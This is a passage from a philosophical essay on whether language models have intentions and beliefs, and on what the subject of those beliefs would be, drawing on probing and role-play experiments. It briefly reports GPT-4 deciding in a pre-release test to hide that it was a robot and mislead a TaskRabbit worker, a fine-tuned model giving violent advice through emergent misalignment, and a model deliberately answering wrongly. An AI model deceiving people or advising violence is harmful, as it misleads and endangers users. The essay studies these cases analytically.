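Later experiments have looked for the same behaviour with simpler tools. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,050 lines of verse and 500 questions. A model that is going to answer a question with "elephant" has to write "an" first, so a representation of the elephant already present at the end of the question could affect the article as well as the noun. The researchers took the average difference between activations for different endings or answers and added it to the activations in new runs. This worked in all the models, changing both the final word and the words leading up to it.

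Ma and Rui reached a more cautious conclusion in *Where's the Plan?* after studying couplets in three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But when they copied activations from one run into another, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

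The two results may be compatible. Adding a strong signal at the line break can show that later layers would respond to a plan there, even if the model normally chooses its rhyme later. Copying activations from another run of the same model comes closer to testing what the model normally uses. So models may commonly be able to write towards a word chosen in advance, but less often choose that word at the line break. In either case, the plan covers one line of verse or one short answer. Longer plans are easier to find in systems that write them down.

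### Agents that keep their plans as text

A language agent is a program built around a language model that keeps text files recording what the agent has observed, its goals and its plans. It passes the relevant parts to the model before each step. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2023) put 25 such agents in a simulated town called Smallville, where they chose actions by describing them in words. Each agent's program prompted the model to score the agent's memories for importance, draw general conclusions from them, and write a plan for the day, which the agent could revise if something unexpected happened.

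One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited people around town, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that most theories of belief and desire imply that such an agent has both. They identify its beliefs with the sentences in its memory, and its desires with the sentences there that describe its desires.

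The argument starts with Robert Stalnaker's view that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The agent acted in ways that would bring about a party. An interpretationist would add that only the goal connects the agent's many conversations. Another proposal is that desires direct attention, and the agents use their goals to decide which new observations to attend to. A representationalist can point to the stored sentences, which play different roles in the program depending on whether they describe the world or a goal.

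Accounts that require experience are harder to satisfy. On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure at the thought that it is the case, so an agent that felt nothing would have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act purely from duty, without any pleasure. That is a good objection to the hedonic theory, but the dutiful person is presumably conscious in other ways. They accept that an agent without experiences would be a borderline case on Schwitzgebel's account, which includes dispositions to have experiences.

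Some of these theories are also very easy to satisfy. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that, on Stalnaker's theory, even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs and desires. Meeting its conditions therefore gives little reason to think that a language agent wants a party in anything like the way a person does. The variety of things the agent did for the party is better evidence.

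### How steady the dispositions are

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat dispositions to act as a separate requirement from representation, and are less confident that language models meet it. They don't think it matters much that a model only produces text, since a person whose whole life consisted of reading and writing messages could still have beliefs and desires. Some models also control robots. PaLM-E, for example, could find a bag of crisps on a counter and pick it up.

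Goldstein and Levinstein's best evidence comes from coding agents. These agents break a request into smaller goals, edit several files, run tests and try something else when the tests fail, often after writing a plan in bullet points. An interpretationist would naturally say that such an agent believes certain things about the code, wants to satisfy the user and intends to carry out the plan. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications.

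One complication in attributing intentions to these agents is that their goals come from the user's instructions. But an agent can intend a goal it didn't invent, just as a builder who follows an architect's drawings intends to build the house. Many agents also start each session with no memory of the last. This rules out long-term plans, but not an intention that lasts an afternoon, and the agents in Smallville kept their memories from day to day. The third complication, which Goldstein and Levinstein take from Raphaël Millière, is more serious. Pretraining, fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's prompt push an agent's behaviour in different directions, and there may be no clear order of priority among them. If so, the agent's behaviour may reflect a patchwork of tendencies rather than a set of goals.

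They regard instability as the greatest threat to attributing intention. A model whose behaviour shifts with the wording of a prompt doesn't seem to be pursuing one aim by whatever means it can find. They consider two replies. The first is that each session may produce a new agent with its own desires, so the one playing chess has no interest in the poem another wrote yesterday. The second is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the varied behaviour, and the model sometimes says what it doesn't believe.

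The second reply is risky because almost any answer might please somebody. Unless its defenders can predict which changes of wording will change the model's behaviour, and in which direction, they are rationalising whatever the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the matter open. Researchers could make progress on it by giving an agent a long task and interrupting it with both irrelevant remarks and good reasons to stop. The agent would fail Bratman's third condition if it abandoned the task whatever the interruption, or if it ignored every interruption.

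### A written plan as an intention or a record

An agent's plan may guide what the agent does, like the shopper's list, or only report what the model's activations had already made likely, like the detective's. The agent might also write a plan because users expect one and then ignore it.

We could test whether a written plan controls what an agent does by editing the plan. Suppose a coding agent has written that it will update the database and then the website. Researchers could pause it, swap the two steps and let it continue. If it now starts with the website, the text controls what it does. If it starts with the database, the text was probably a record of a plan that exists elsewhere. The agent might also notice that the new order would break the website and change it back. That would be more like an intention than blindly following the edited plan would be, because it would show that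 the agent treats the steps as means to an end. To rule out that the agent is just going back to the original request, the researchers would also have to vary the order given in the request.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* discusses a trial of GPT-4 from before its release in 2023. Testers gave the model a task that required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, and let it hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit. In the reasoning they had asked for, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and it then misled the worker. The sentence looks like an intention to deceive, but the testers had supplied the goal, and nobody tested whether the model would have lied without writing the sentence first. Millière and Buckner count the case as a challenge to the claim that models can't form communicative intentions at all, while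 stressing that it is a single anecdote.

A written plan that passed the editing test would settle what to do better than the rhyming features do. The model may have represented several plans while writing, but the file contains only one when the next step begins. That plan also stays in the file until something changes it, and later steps can use it to work out the means of carrying it out. But a sentence in a file isn't an intention by itself, just as a shopping list separated from its shopper isn't an intention to buy butter.

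A plan that a language agent writes to a file could be part of an intention. Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) described Otto, a man with memory loss who writes down the address of a museum and looks it up when he wants to go there. They argued that the notebook entry is part of his belief about where the museum is, because he relies on it as other people rely on memory. If they are right, an entry in his to-do list could also be part of an intention. In the same way, a language agent's intention would be its plan together with its tendency to follow the plan, protect it from irrelevant changes and revise it for good reasons. People who reject the argument about Otto can say that the file only serves as a reminder. They would then have to look for the intention in the model's activations each time it reads the file.

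### Whether words need a speaker's intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye use the supposed lack of intentions to reach a conclusion about language:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever or whatever produces them has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have those intentions or attitudes.
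3. Therefore, what language models produce has no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Yet most people would judge that she said something false. Sita's intention seems to have determined which kind of bat she was talking about, even though the situation suggested the other kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since no string of letters means anything in itself and a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions. "Boot", for instance, can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada.

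The example shows that a speaker's intention can outweigh the context, but not that context is powerless when there is no intention. If someone asks a chatbot which mammals can fly and it answers "bats", the question seems to leave only one possible meaning for the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers pick the animal because that reading is useful to them, and that these readers are in effect pretending a competent speaker wrote the answer. This explains how people can learn from meaningless text. But if conventions and context always led competent readers to the same reading, it would be unclear what the answer lacked.

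Their second premise requires only implicit intentions, since young children don't think explicitly about meaning. An implicit intention is a connection between an inner representation and behaviour. If a thought about the animal explains why Sita says "bat", she implicitly intends to talk about the animal. They argue that models lack even this, because a model receives the token "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about, has learned only how tokens go together, and picks its next token partly at random.

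But that is only the starting list, and the vectors for the two kinds of bat can differ in later layers. In the verse experiment, an inner state also did explain why the model wrote "rabbit". By their definition, that looks like an implicit intention if the state is about rabbits. They would deny that it is about rabbits, because one could interpret any set of vectors in endlessly many ways. But one could say the same about patterns of firing in Sita's brain. The second premise therefore depends on what gives an internal state its content, and the way models process tokens doesn't establish that premise.

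### Replies from deference and conceptual role

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against Mandelkern and Linzen's appeal to inherited reference, or deference, on the grounds that inheriting a name requires an intention. Saul Kripke pointed out that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that belonging to a community of English speakers doesn't determine which kind of bat someone means by "bat". The point about "bat" is stronger, because a model that repeats "Napoleon" in the usual way isn't giving the name to something new, as Kripke would be.

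Cappelen and Dever propose that a name used by a system refers to the main causal source of the information the system received in training about the bearer of that name, which does not require the system to have intentions. One objection is that millions of people are called Muhammad. Either none of them is the main source or Muhammad Ali is, in which case a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to the proposal as it stands, but the proposal could also count information in the current conversation. The customer would then be the main source, and the system would still not need an intention.

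Defenders of conceptual role theory reply that a word gets its meaning from its place in reasoning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a model's internal states have such roles and cause what it writes, so its words have the intentions that go with those roles. The idea works best for logical words. Someone who uses "and" correctly will infer "A and B" from the two claims A and B, and will infer either claim from "A and B". If a model does the same, perhaps its "and" means what ours does.

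Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern. An AND-gate gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high, but it isn't saying anything. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B are claims that can be true or false, and they hold that a model's sentences aren't claims. They are right that the pattern for "and" is not enough by itself. However, Piantadosi and Hill can say that A and B also have roles, which connect them with many other words, whereas the circuit's inputs have hardly any such connections. To avoid assuming their conclusion, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would then have to show that even the whole network of roles doesn't determine the meanings.

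Freire and colleagues describe another proposal, from Jumbly Grindrod, that relies on neither speakers' intentions nor conceptual roles. It uses Ruth Millikan's theory, on which words have their own functions and carry content when they perform those functions by matching something in the world. Freire and colleagues point out that, even if this works, it wouldn't show that a model produces the match intentionally. So one can deny the first premise of the argument for meaninglessness and still agree that models intend nothing.

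Assertion may require more than meaning. On a traditional view, to assert that a train is late is to say so with the intention of getting someone to believe it. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Tim Bayne (2024) look at how children come to make assertions. They conclude that we need a category of proto-assertion, short of the full adult act, and they place chatbots in it.

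## Whether the belief would belong to the model, a character or a conversation

Assertions and beliefs must belong to some subject. A language model will say that the Sun goes round the Earth when playing Aristotle, and say the opposite when teaching a pupil. Counting everything it writes as evidence of its beliefs would imply that it believes nearly every claim and its denial, so we need a reason to count only some of it. A common objection is that no such reason exists, because the model only produces characters and no single subject holds any of their views.

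This is an objection to attributing belief and intention. It doesn't affect representation, which needs no believer.

### Role-play without a player

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, distinguish a simulator from the characters it produces, which they call "simulacra". The simulator consists of the network, the program that picks each token, and the chat window. They think it is wrong to ascribe beliefs or goals to a chatbot, although a character can appear to have them if the model plays it convincingly. In their view, "it is role-play all the way down", so users who trick a chatbot into making threats haven't uncovered its real personality.

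Shanahan notes in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that the role-play framing lets us describe models in human terms fairly safely. But a human who plays a role also has beliefs of their own. An actor playing Macbeth knows that he is in a theatre and that there is no dagger. If models role-play in this sense, something has beliefs about the play, and the objection fails. If "role-play" is only a comparison, it describes the output well but doesn't show that nothing behind the character has beliefs. Shanahan and colleagues also admit that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once the system can send emails.

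In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) attributes beliefs to the model itself. He adopts an interpretationist view because it gives models the best chance of having beliefs. In an informal test, he asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Honoré de Balzac's wedding. It answered that Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, and was not in Rome that day. It also named Berdychiv when Frankish asked where Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author, Balzac, got married. He thinks we could have predicted these answers only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married there. In one of his other trials it answered Paris, but he still credits it with millions of beliefs.

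On this view, desires depend on a system's needs, and Frankish thinks a language model has no needs that it could satisfy by informing or warning anyone. Just as a chess program wants only to play chess, a language model wants only to play the "chat game", whose rules require replies to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for one session, for example by asking for fiction. Models are therefore "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but almost no desires.

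This account can answer the objection about characters. If the rules of the chat game call for fiction, the player can say, in the role of Aristotle, that the Sun moves, and not believe it. But a single desire to play the game explains too little of what models do. Frankish attributes more desires to people because their speech fits with the rest of their behavior, and coding agents now do things besides talk. Knowing that an agent wants to play the chat game doesn't tell us which file it will edit. A desire to give cooperative replies would also lead us to expect that models won't recommend violence to users who didn't ask for it, but some fine-tuned models do.

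Frankish also leaves open what the player is. He rules out the abstract model because abstract things can't cause anything, and assumes the player is a physical copy of the model running on a server. He allows that there may be a case for treating each chat session as a separate agent.

### Candidates for the believer

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), takes up this question without assuming that models have minds. He speaks of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, he wants a candidate that does the actual processing, lasts through a conversation, is coherent, has the quasi-beliefs it appears to have, and forms a single system. The main candidates differ in how long they last:

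| Candidate | Same subject as long as | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | The weights stay the same | It says conflicting things in different conversations |
| Physical instance | One machine keeps running the network | One conversation can use several machines, and one machine can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | One conversation continues on one network | A user can change its character halfway through |
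| Thread | One conversation continues, even on another network | A change of network replaces all its internal states |
| Persona | The same character recurs | Different conversations can give it different information |

Chalmers rejects the trained network as the subject of beliefs because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently from one context to another. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) agree that we can't predict a network's behaviour well enough by attributing one set of beliefs and desires to it. As interpretationists, they look for a subject whose beliefs and desires are coherent and fairly simple. They also warn against dividing the system too finely. If every reply had its own subject, no subject would contradict itself, but knowing what one believed wouldn't help us predict the next reply.

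The physical instance is also a poor candidate for what holds the belief. A company may process a user's first message in New York, the second in Texas and the third in California, and each machine may be handling other people's conversations at the same time. Chalmers therefore prefers a virtual candidate. A company can also switch between networks during a conversation, for instance to use a slower one for hard questions, so he settles on the thread, which continues as long as each network takes over the conversation from the one before.

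### From one token to the next

Jonathan Birch (2025) doubts that anything in a conversation lasts long enough to be a subject. Many philosophers, following Derek Parfit, think that a person continues to exist because their memories, beliefs and character carry over from one moment to the next. Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a language model with the next, and that this is too little for a subject to persist. He calls the character we seem to be talking to a "persisting interlocutor illusion".

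Beckmann and Butlin reply that he has overlooked what attention heads do. At each position in the text, a head stores a "key", which indicates what kind of information is there, and a "value", which contains the information. Later positions use the keys to find the values they need. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after position 101, it can draw on the previous 100 positions through

8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions = 64,000 links

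each of which carries 128 numbers. Some of what they carry resembles mental states. In the couplet about the carrot, for example, attention carries the planned word "rabbit" forward from the line break to the words that follow.

Beckmann and Butlin also use this to argue against the thread. Suppose a company switches networks after "His hunger". The new network receives the words but can't use the old keys and values, so it must compute its own from the text. It may plan a different ending, such as "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit". They conclude that the conversation has had two minds, one after the other, and that the virtual instance is a better candidate than the thread.

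Their reply to Birch isn't decisive, though. If W is the network's weights and x₁, …, x_t is the text so far, the stored keys and values are

K_t = f(W, x₁, …, x_t)

apart from tiny rounding differences. So the 64,000 links carry nothing that the text and the weights don't already determine. Companies rely on this when they move a conversation to another machine, since they usually send only the text and let the same network rebuild the rest. Beckmann and Butlin say that this may interrupt the subject's continuity without breaking it. But if rebuilding is enough, what preserves the subject is the transcript and the weights, which are just what Birch mentioned. The disagreement is then about whether a mind can continue by reliable reconstruction, and the number of links doesn't settle it.

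### A character that returns

A virtual instance can still change character. A user may talk a polite assistant into behaving like a villain, after which its earlier beliefs and desires no longer predict what it says. Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider personas, which are stable patterns of behaviour that we can recognise again and interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The helpful assistant qualifies because developers train models to return to it, but a ghost that a model plays once for a bedtime story may not.

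There is evidence that personas have a basis inside the network. Lu and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. Four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the direction that accounted for the most variation ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon.

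Betley and colleagues produced a second persona by accident when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began expressing hatred of humans and giving violent advice on unrelated subjects. Later researchers traced this "emergent misalignment" to directions in activation space. Adding such a direction made other models behave badly, and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour. Examples of insecure code seem unlikely to have taught the model a villain's political views, so the persona was probably available in the model before fine-tuning.

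Beckmann and Butlin introduce two views on which the persona helps to determine the subject of belief. On the instance-persona view, the subject is one conversation's instance in one persona, so if a user turned the assistant into a villain, the villain would be a new subject. On the model-persona view, the subject is the network in that persona, wherever it occurs, so the assistant would be the same believer when helping a student in one conversation and a nurse in another.

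The model-persona view suits general knowledge, since both assistants will say that Paris is in France, but it is less suited to what people tell them. If the nurse tells one assistant that she is allergic to penicillin, that assistant will take this into account and the other can't. On the model-persona view, a single believer would then both know and not know about her allergy. The instance-persona view avoids this, but it implies that every new chat creates a new believer. Beckmann and Butlin allow that there may be no single correct answer, and that one network could have several minds of different kinds.

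### Playing Darwin

One way to test whether a character has beliefs of its own is to check whether the network's truth-tracking state changes when the model plays that character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, did this with 15 historical characters, of whom ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin, and five were typical figures of their time. For each character, they collected 120 false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether", and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

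They used Llama 3.3 70B, and repeated the main experiments on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. They introduced the characters in four ways:

1. A prompt described the character and what people knew at the time.
2. The prompt contained up to 32 biographical questions with answers in the first person.
3. Fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character.
4. A longer "character training" began with a written account of the character's outlook, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted it, and then trained it on descriptions of itself as the character.

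For comparison, they also produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice. In each case they used linear truth probes, scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also had the model assert a false claim and then asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and checked whether it used the claim to answer other questions. These were the results for Llama:

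| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models identified themselves as the character 98 per cent of the time, but their truth scores hardly changed. They usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while still speaking as the character. When challenged on claims that were both true and accepted in the character's time, they defended them in 65 per cent of cases, so they weren't simply agreeing with every challenge. Prompting also changed what the models said but had little effect on the probe's readings. Character training changed the readings more, and after it Llama was also much more likely to deny modern truths that the character would have rejected.

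If the probe tracks what the model takes to be true, a Darwin character created by a prompt is more like an actor's part than a separate believer. But not everything in the model is role-play, because some part of the network still represents the aether theory as false while the character praises it. After character training, the character is harder to separate from the model.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn, however, that the probe may track how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text, instead of belief. Their results give this concern some support. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on average after fine-tuning, which had added only 0.05. They must therefore have scored about 0.38 when the model wasn't playing a character, well above the average for falsehoods. A probe that responded partly to plausibility would produce this pattern, since a claim about the aether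 sounds more scientific than an obvious falsehood. On the other hand, the direction that distinguished claims a character would accept from those it would reject was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so the probe wasn't just detecting what a character such as Darwin would say. Claims with higher scores were also more likely to survive a challenge, though the correlation was only 0.21.

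The comparison with emergent misalignment is also limited by a difference in subject matter. The rise of 0.28 was for claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed people who committed them, which are very different from claims about the aether. The gap remained when character training used the same amount of data, but the difference in subject matter might explain part of it.

Other evidence suggests that truth-tracking depends on the persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite Lampinen and colleagues (2026), who found that the statements a model represents as true along a single direction vary with the character it is playing. This is hard to reconcile with the small changes in Llama, unless the result depends on the model, the character or how the experimenters introduced the character. A study that used the same characters and probes in several models would help explain the difference.

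### Branches of the same reasoning

Two conversations with the same network can also end in different conclusions without any change of character. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers to 16 questions, then tested how much of it belongs to the network and how much to a single run. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 30 cases from each of their three domains (kidney disease, the game Werewolf and social science experiments). For each case, they had the model reason about the question five separate times, without asking for a number. They then split each run into five branches that shared its reasoning and asked for a probability on each branch, which gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers per model in each domain.

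If the beliefs belonged only to the network, it shouldn't matter which piece of reasoning came before an answer. The researchers measured how much it mattered with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between pieces of reasoning / total variance for the case

An ICC of 0 would mean that the reasoning made no difference, and an ICC of 1 would mean that all five answers after the same reasoning were identical. The typical ICC was about 0.5, so the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

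In a second test, they sampled 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped predict answers given after another, but answers that followed the same reasoning were usually better predictors, sometimes by a wide margin. An interpretationist could say that the network has a tendency to believe certain things about a patient, and that each run turns this tendency into a more definite belief.

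This doesn't show that each run is a separate believer. If we could rewind a doctor's morning and let her think about the same patient again, she might reach a different estimate, but she would be the same doctor. Unlike the doctor, though, a network can run all five lines of reasoning at once, and no run has access to the others. The wording of the shared text might also influence the answers. A model that has just written "highly suspicious" may give a high number to match. Researchers could test this by rewriting the reasoning in neutral language and checking whether the answers stayed close to each other.

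### New belief, new role or new wording

All these experiments are hard to interpret because they change what a model reads. A new context may give the model a reason to revise a belief, lead it to play a character, or just tell it what to write. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives examples of each.

When a prompt told Google's Gemini "You are Qwen", it was very difficult to get Gemini to admit to being anything else. Smith and colleagues think the prompt changed its belief about which model it was. "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect, which suggests that Gemini wasn't only obeying the prompt. Role-play was easier to end. In one scenario, a prompt made Gemini 2.5 Pro a secret agent who had to reassure the President about a security breach. It wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture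 and steady voice. After scenarios from the same collection, the model nearly always answered as Gemini again when it was told it could stop role-playing and was asked about itself.

In the third example, a prompt told Gemma 3 27B to answer a dangerous question with a single letter. It often gave a wrong letter and then said it had done so on purpose. A model that wanted to mislead the user would hardly have admitted this, so Smith and colleagues suggest it was trying to follow the format instruction without helping.

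The distinction may explain why two experiments with truth probes on the same Llama model seem to disagree. Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive prompt made the probes classify a false claim as true. In the other experiment, prompting Llama to be Darwin had little effect on the probes. The persuasive prompt argued that the claim was true, while the Darwin prompt only described somebody who believed such things. This explanation is a conjecture, because the claims and probe details also differed.

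An experiment could separate the three possibilities by using the same content each time. Suppose a library normally closes at six. One prompt would include a notice that it closes at four today, another would ask the model to play a librarian who thinks it closes at four, and a third would tell it to write "four" whenever anyone asks. The predictions would be:

| What changed | After "stop pretending" | When planning a visitor's afternoon | Truth score for "closes at four" |
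|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Still says four | Arrives before four | Rises |
| Role | Says six | Arrives before four only if the librarian is planning | Stays low |
| Wording | Says six once the instruction ends | Arrives before six | Stays low |

No column is enough by itself. "Stop pretending" implies that the model has been pretending, so an obliging model might respond by giving up a real belief. Researchers would therefore also need to say it to models that had read the notice. They should also give some models a good reason to change their minds, such as a second notice cancelling the first. A model that had formed a belief should return to six after reading the second notice, but not after being told to stop pretending.

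### People in roles

People speak in roles too. A waiter who finds the soup disgusting may recommend it warmly, and a teacher can be strict at school and easily persuaded at home. People also contradict themselves, and Smolin and Wilder point out that human answers change with the wording of a question and break the rules of probability. We don't conclude that these people have no beliefs, or that the waiter is a different person at work and at home. So the objection was wrong to suppose that conflicting answers by themselves show that a language model has no beliefs.

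The comparison fails in other respects. The waiter orders something else when he is off duty, and we can infer from this what he thought of the soup. Smith and colleagues note that a model which only converses gives us no such evidence, because everything it does is something it says. Models that act as agents are better subjects in this respect, since a coding agent's edits can contradict what it says about the code. We also usually know roughly what people and animals want, so we can work out their beliefs from what they do, but it is much less clear what a model wants. A model's beliefs also seem to depend on context far more than ours do.

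People also carry their memories from one role to the next. A teacher who tells her class that nobody should shout, and then shouts at her children, can notice the conflict and feel she has to do something about it. Within one conversation, a language model can do something similar if a user points out that it has contradicted itself. But if the same model tells one user that a drug is safe and another that it is dangerous, it has no opportunity to compare the two answers unless someone copies one conversation into the other.
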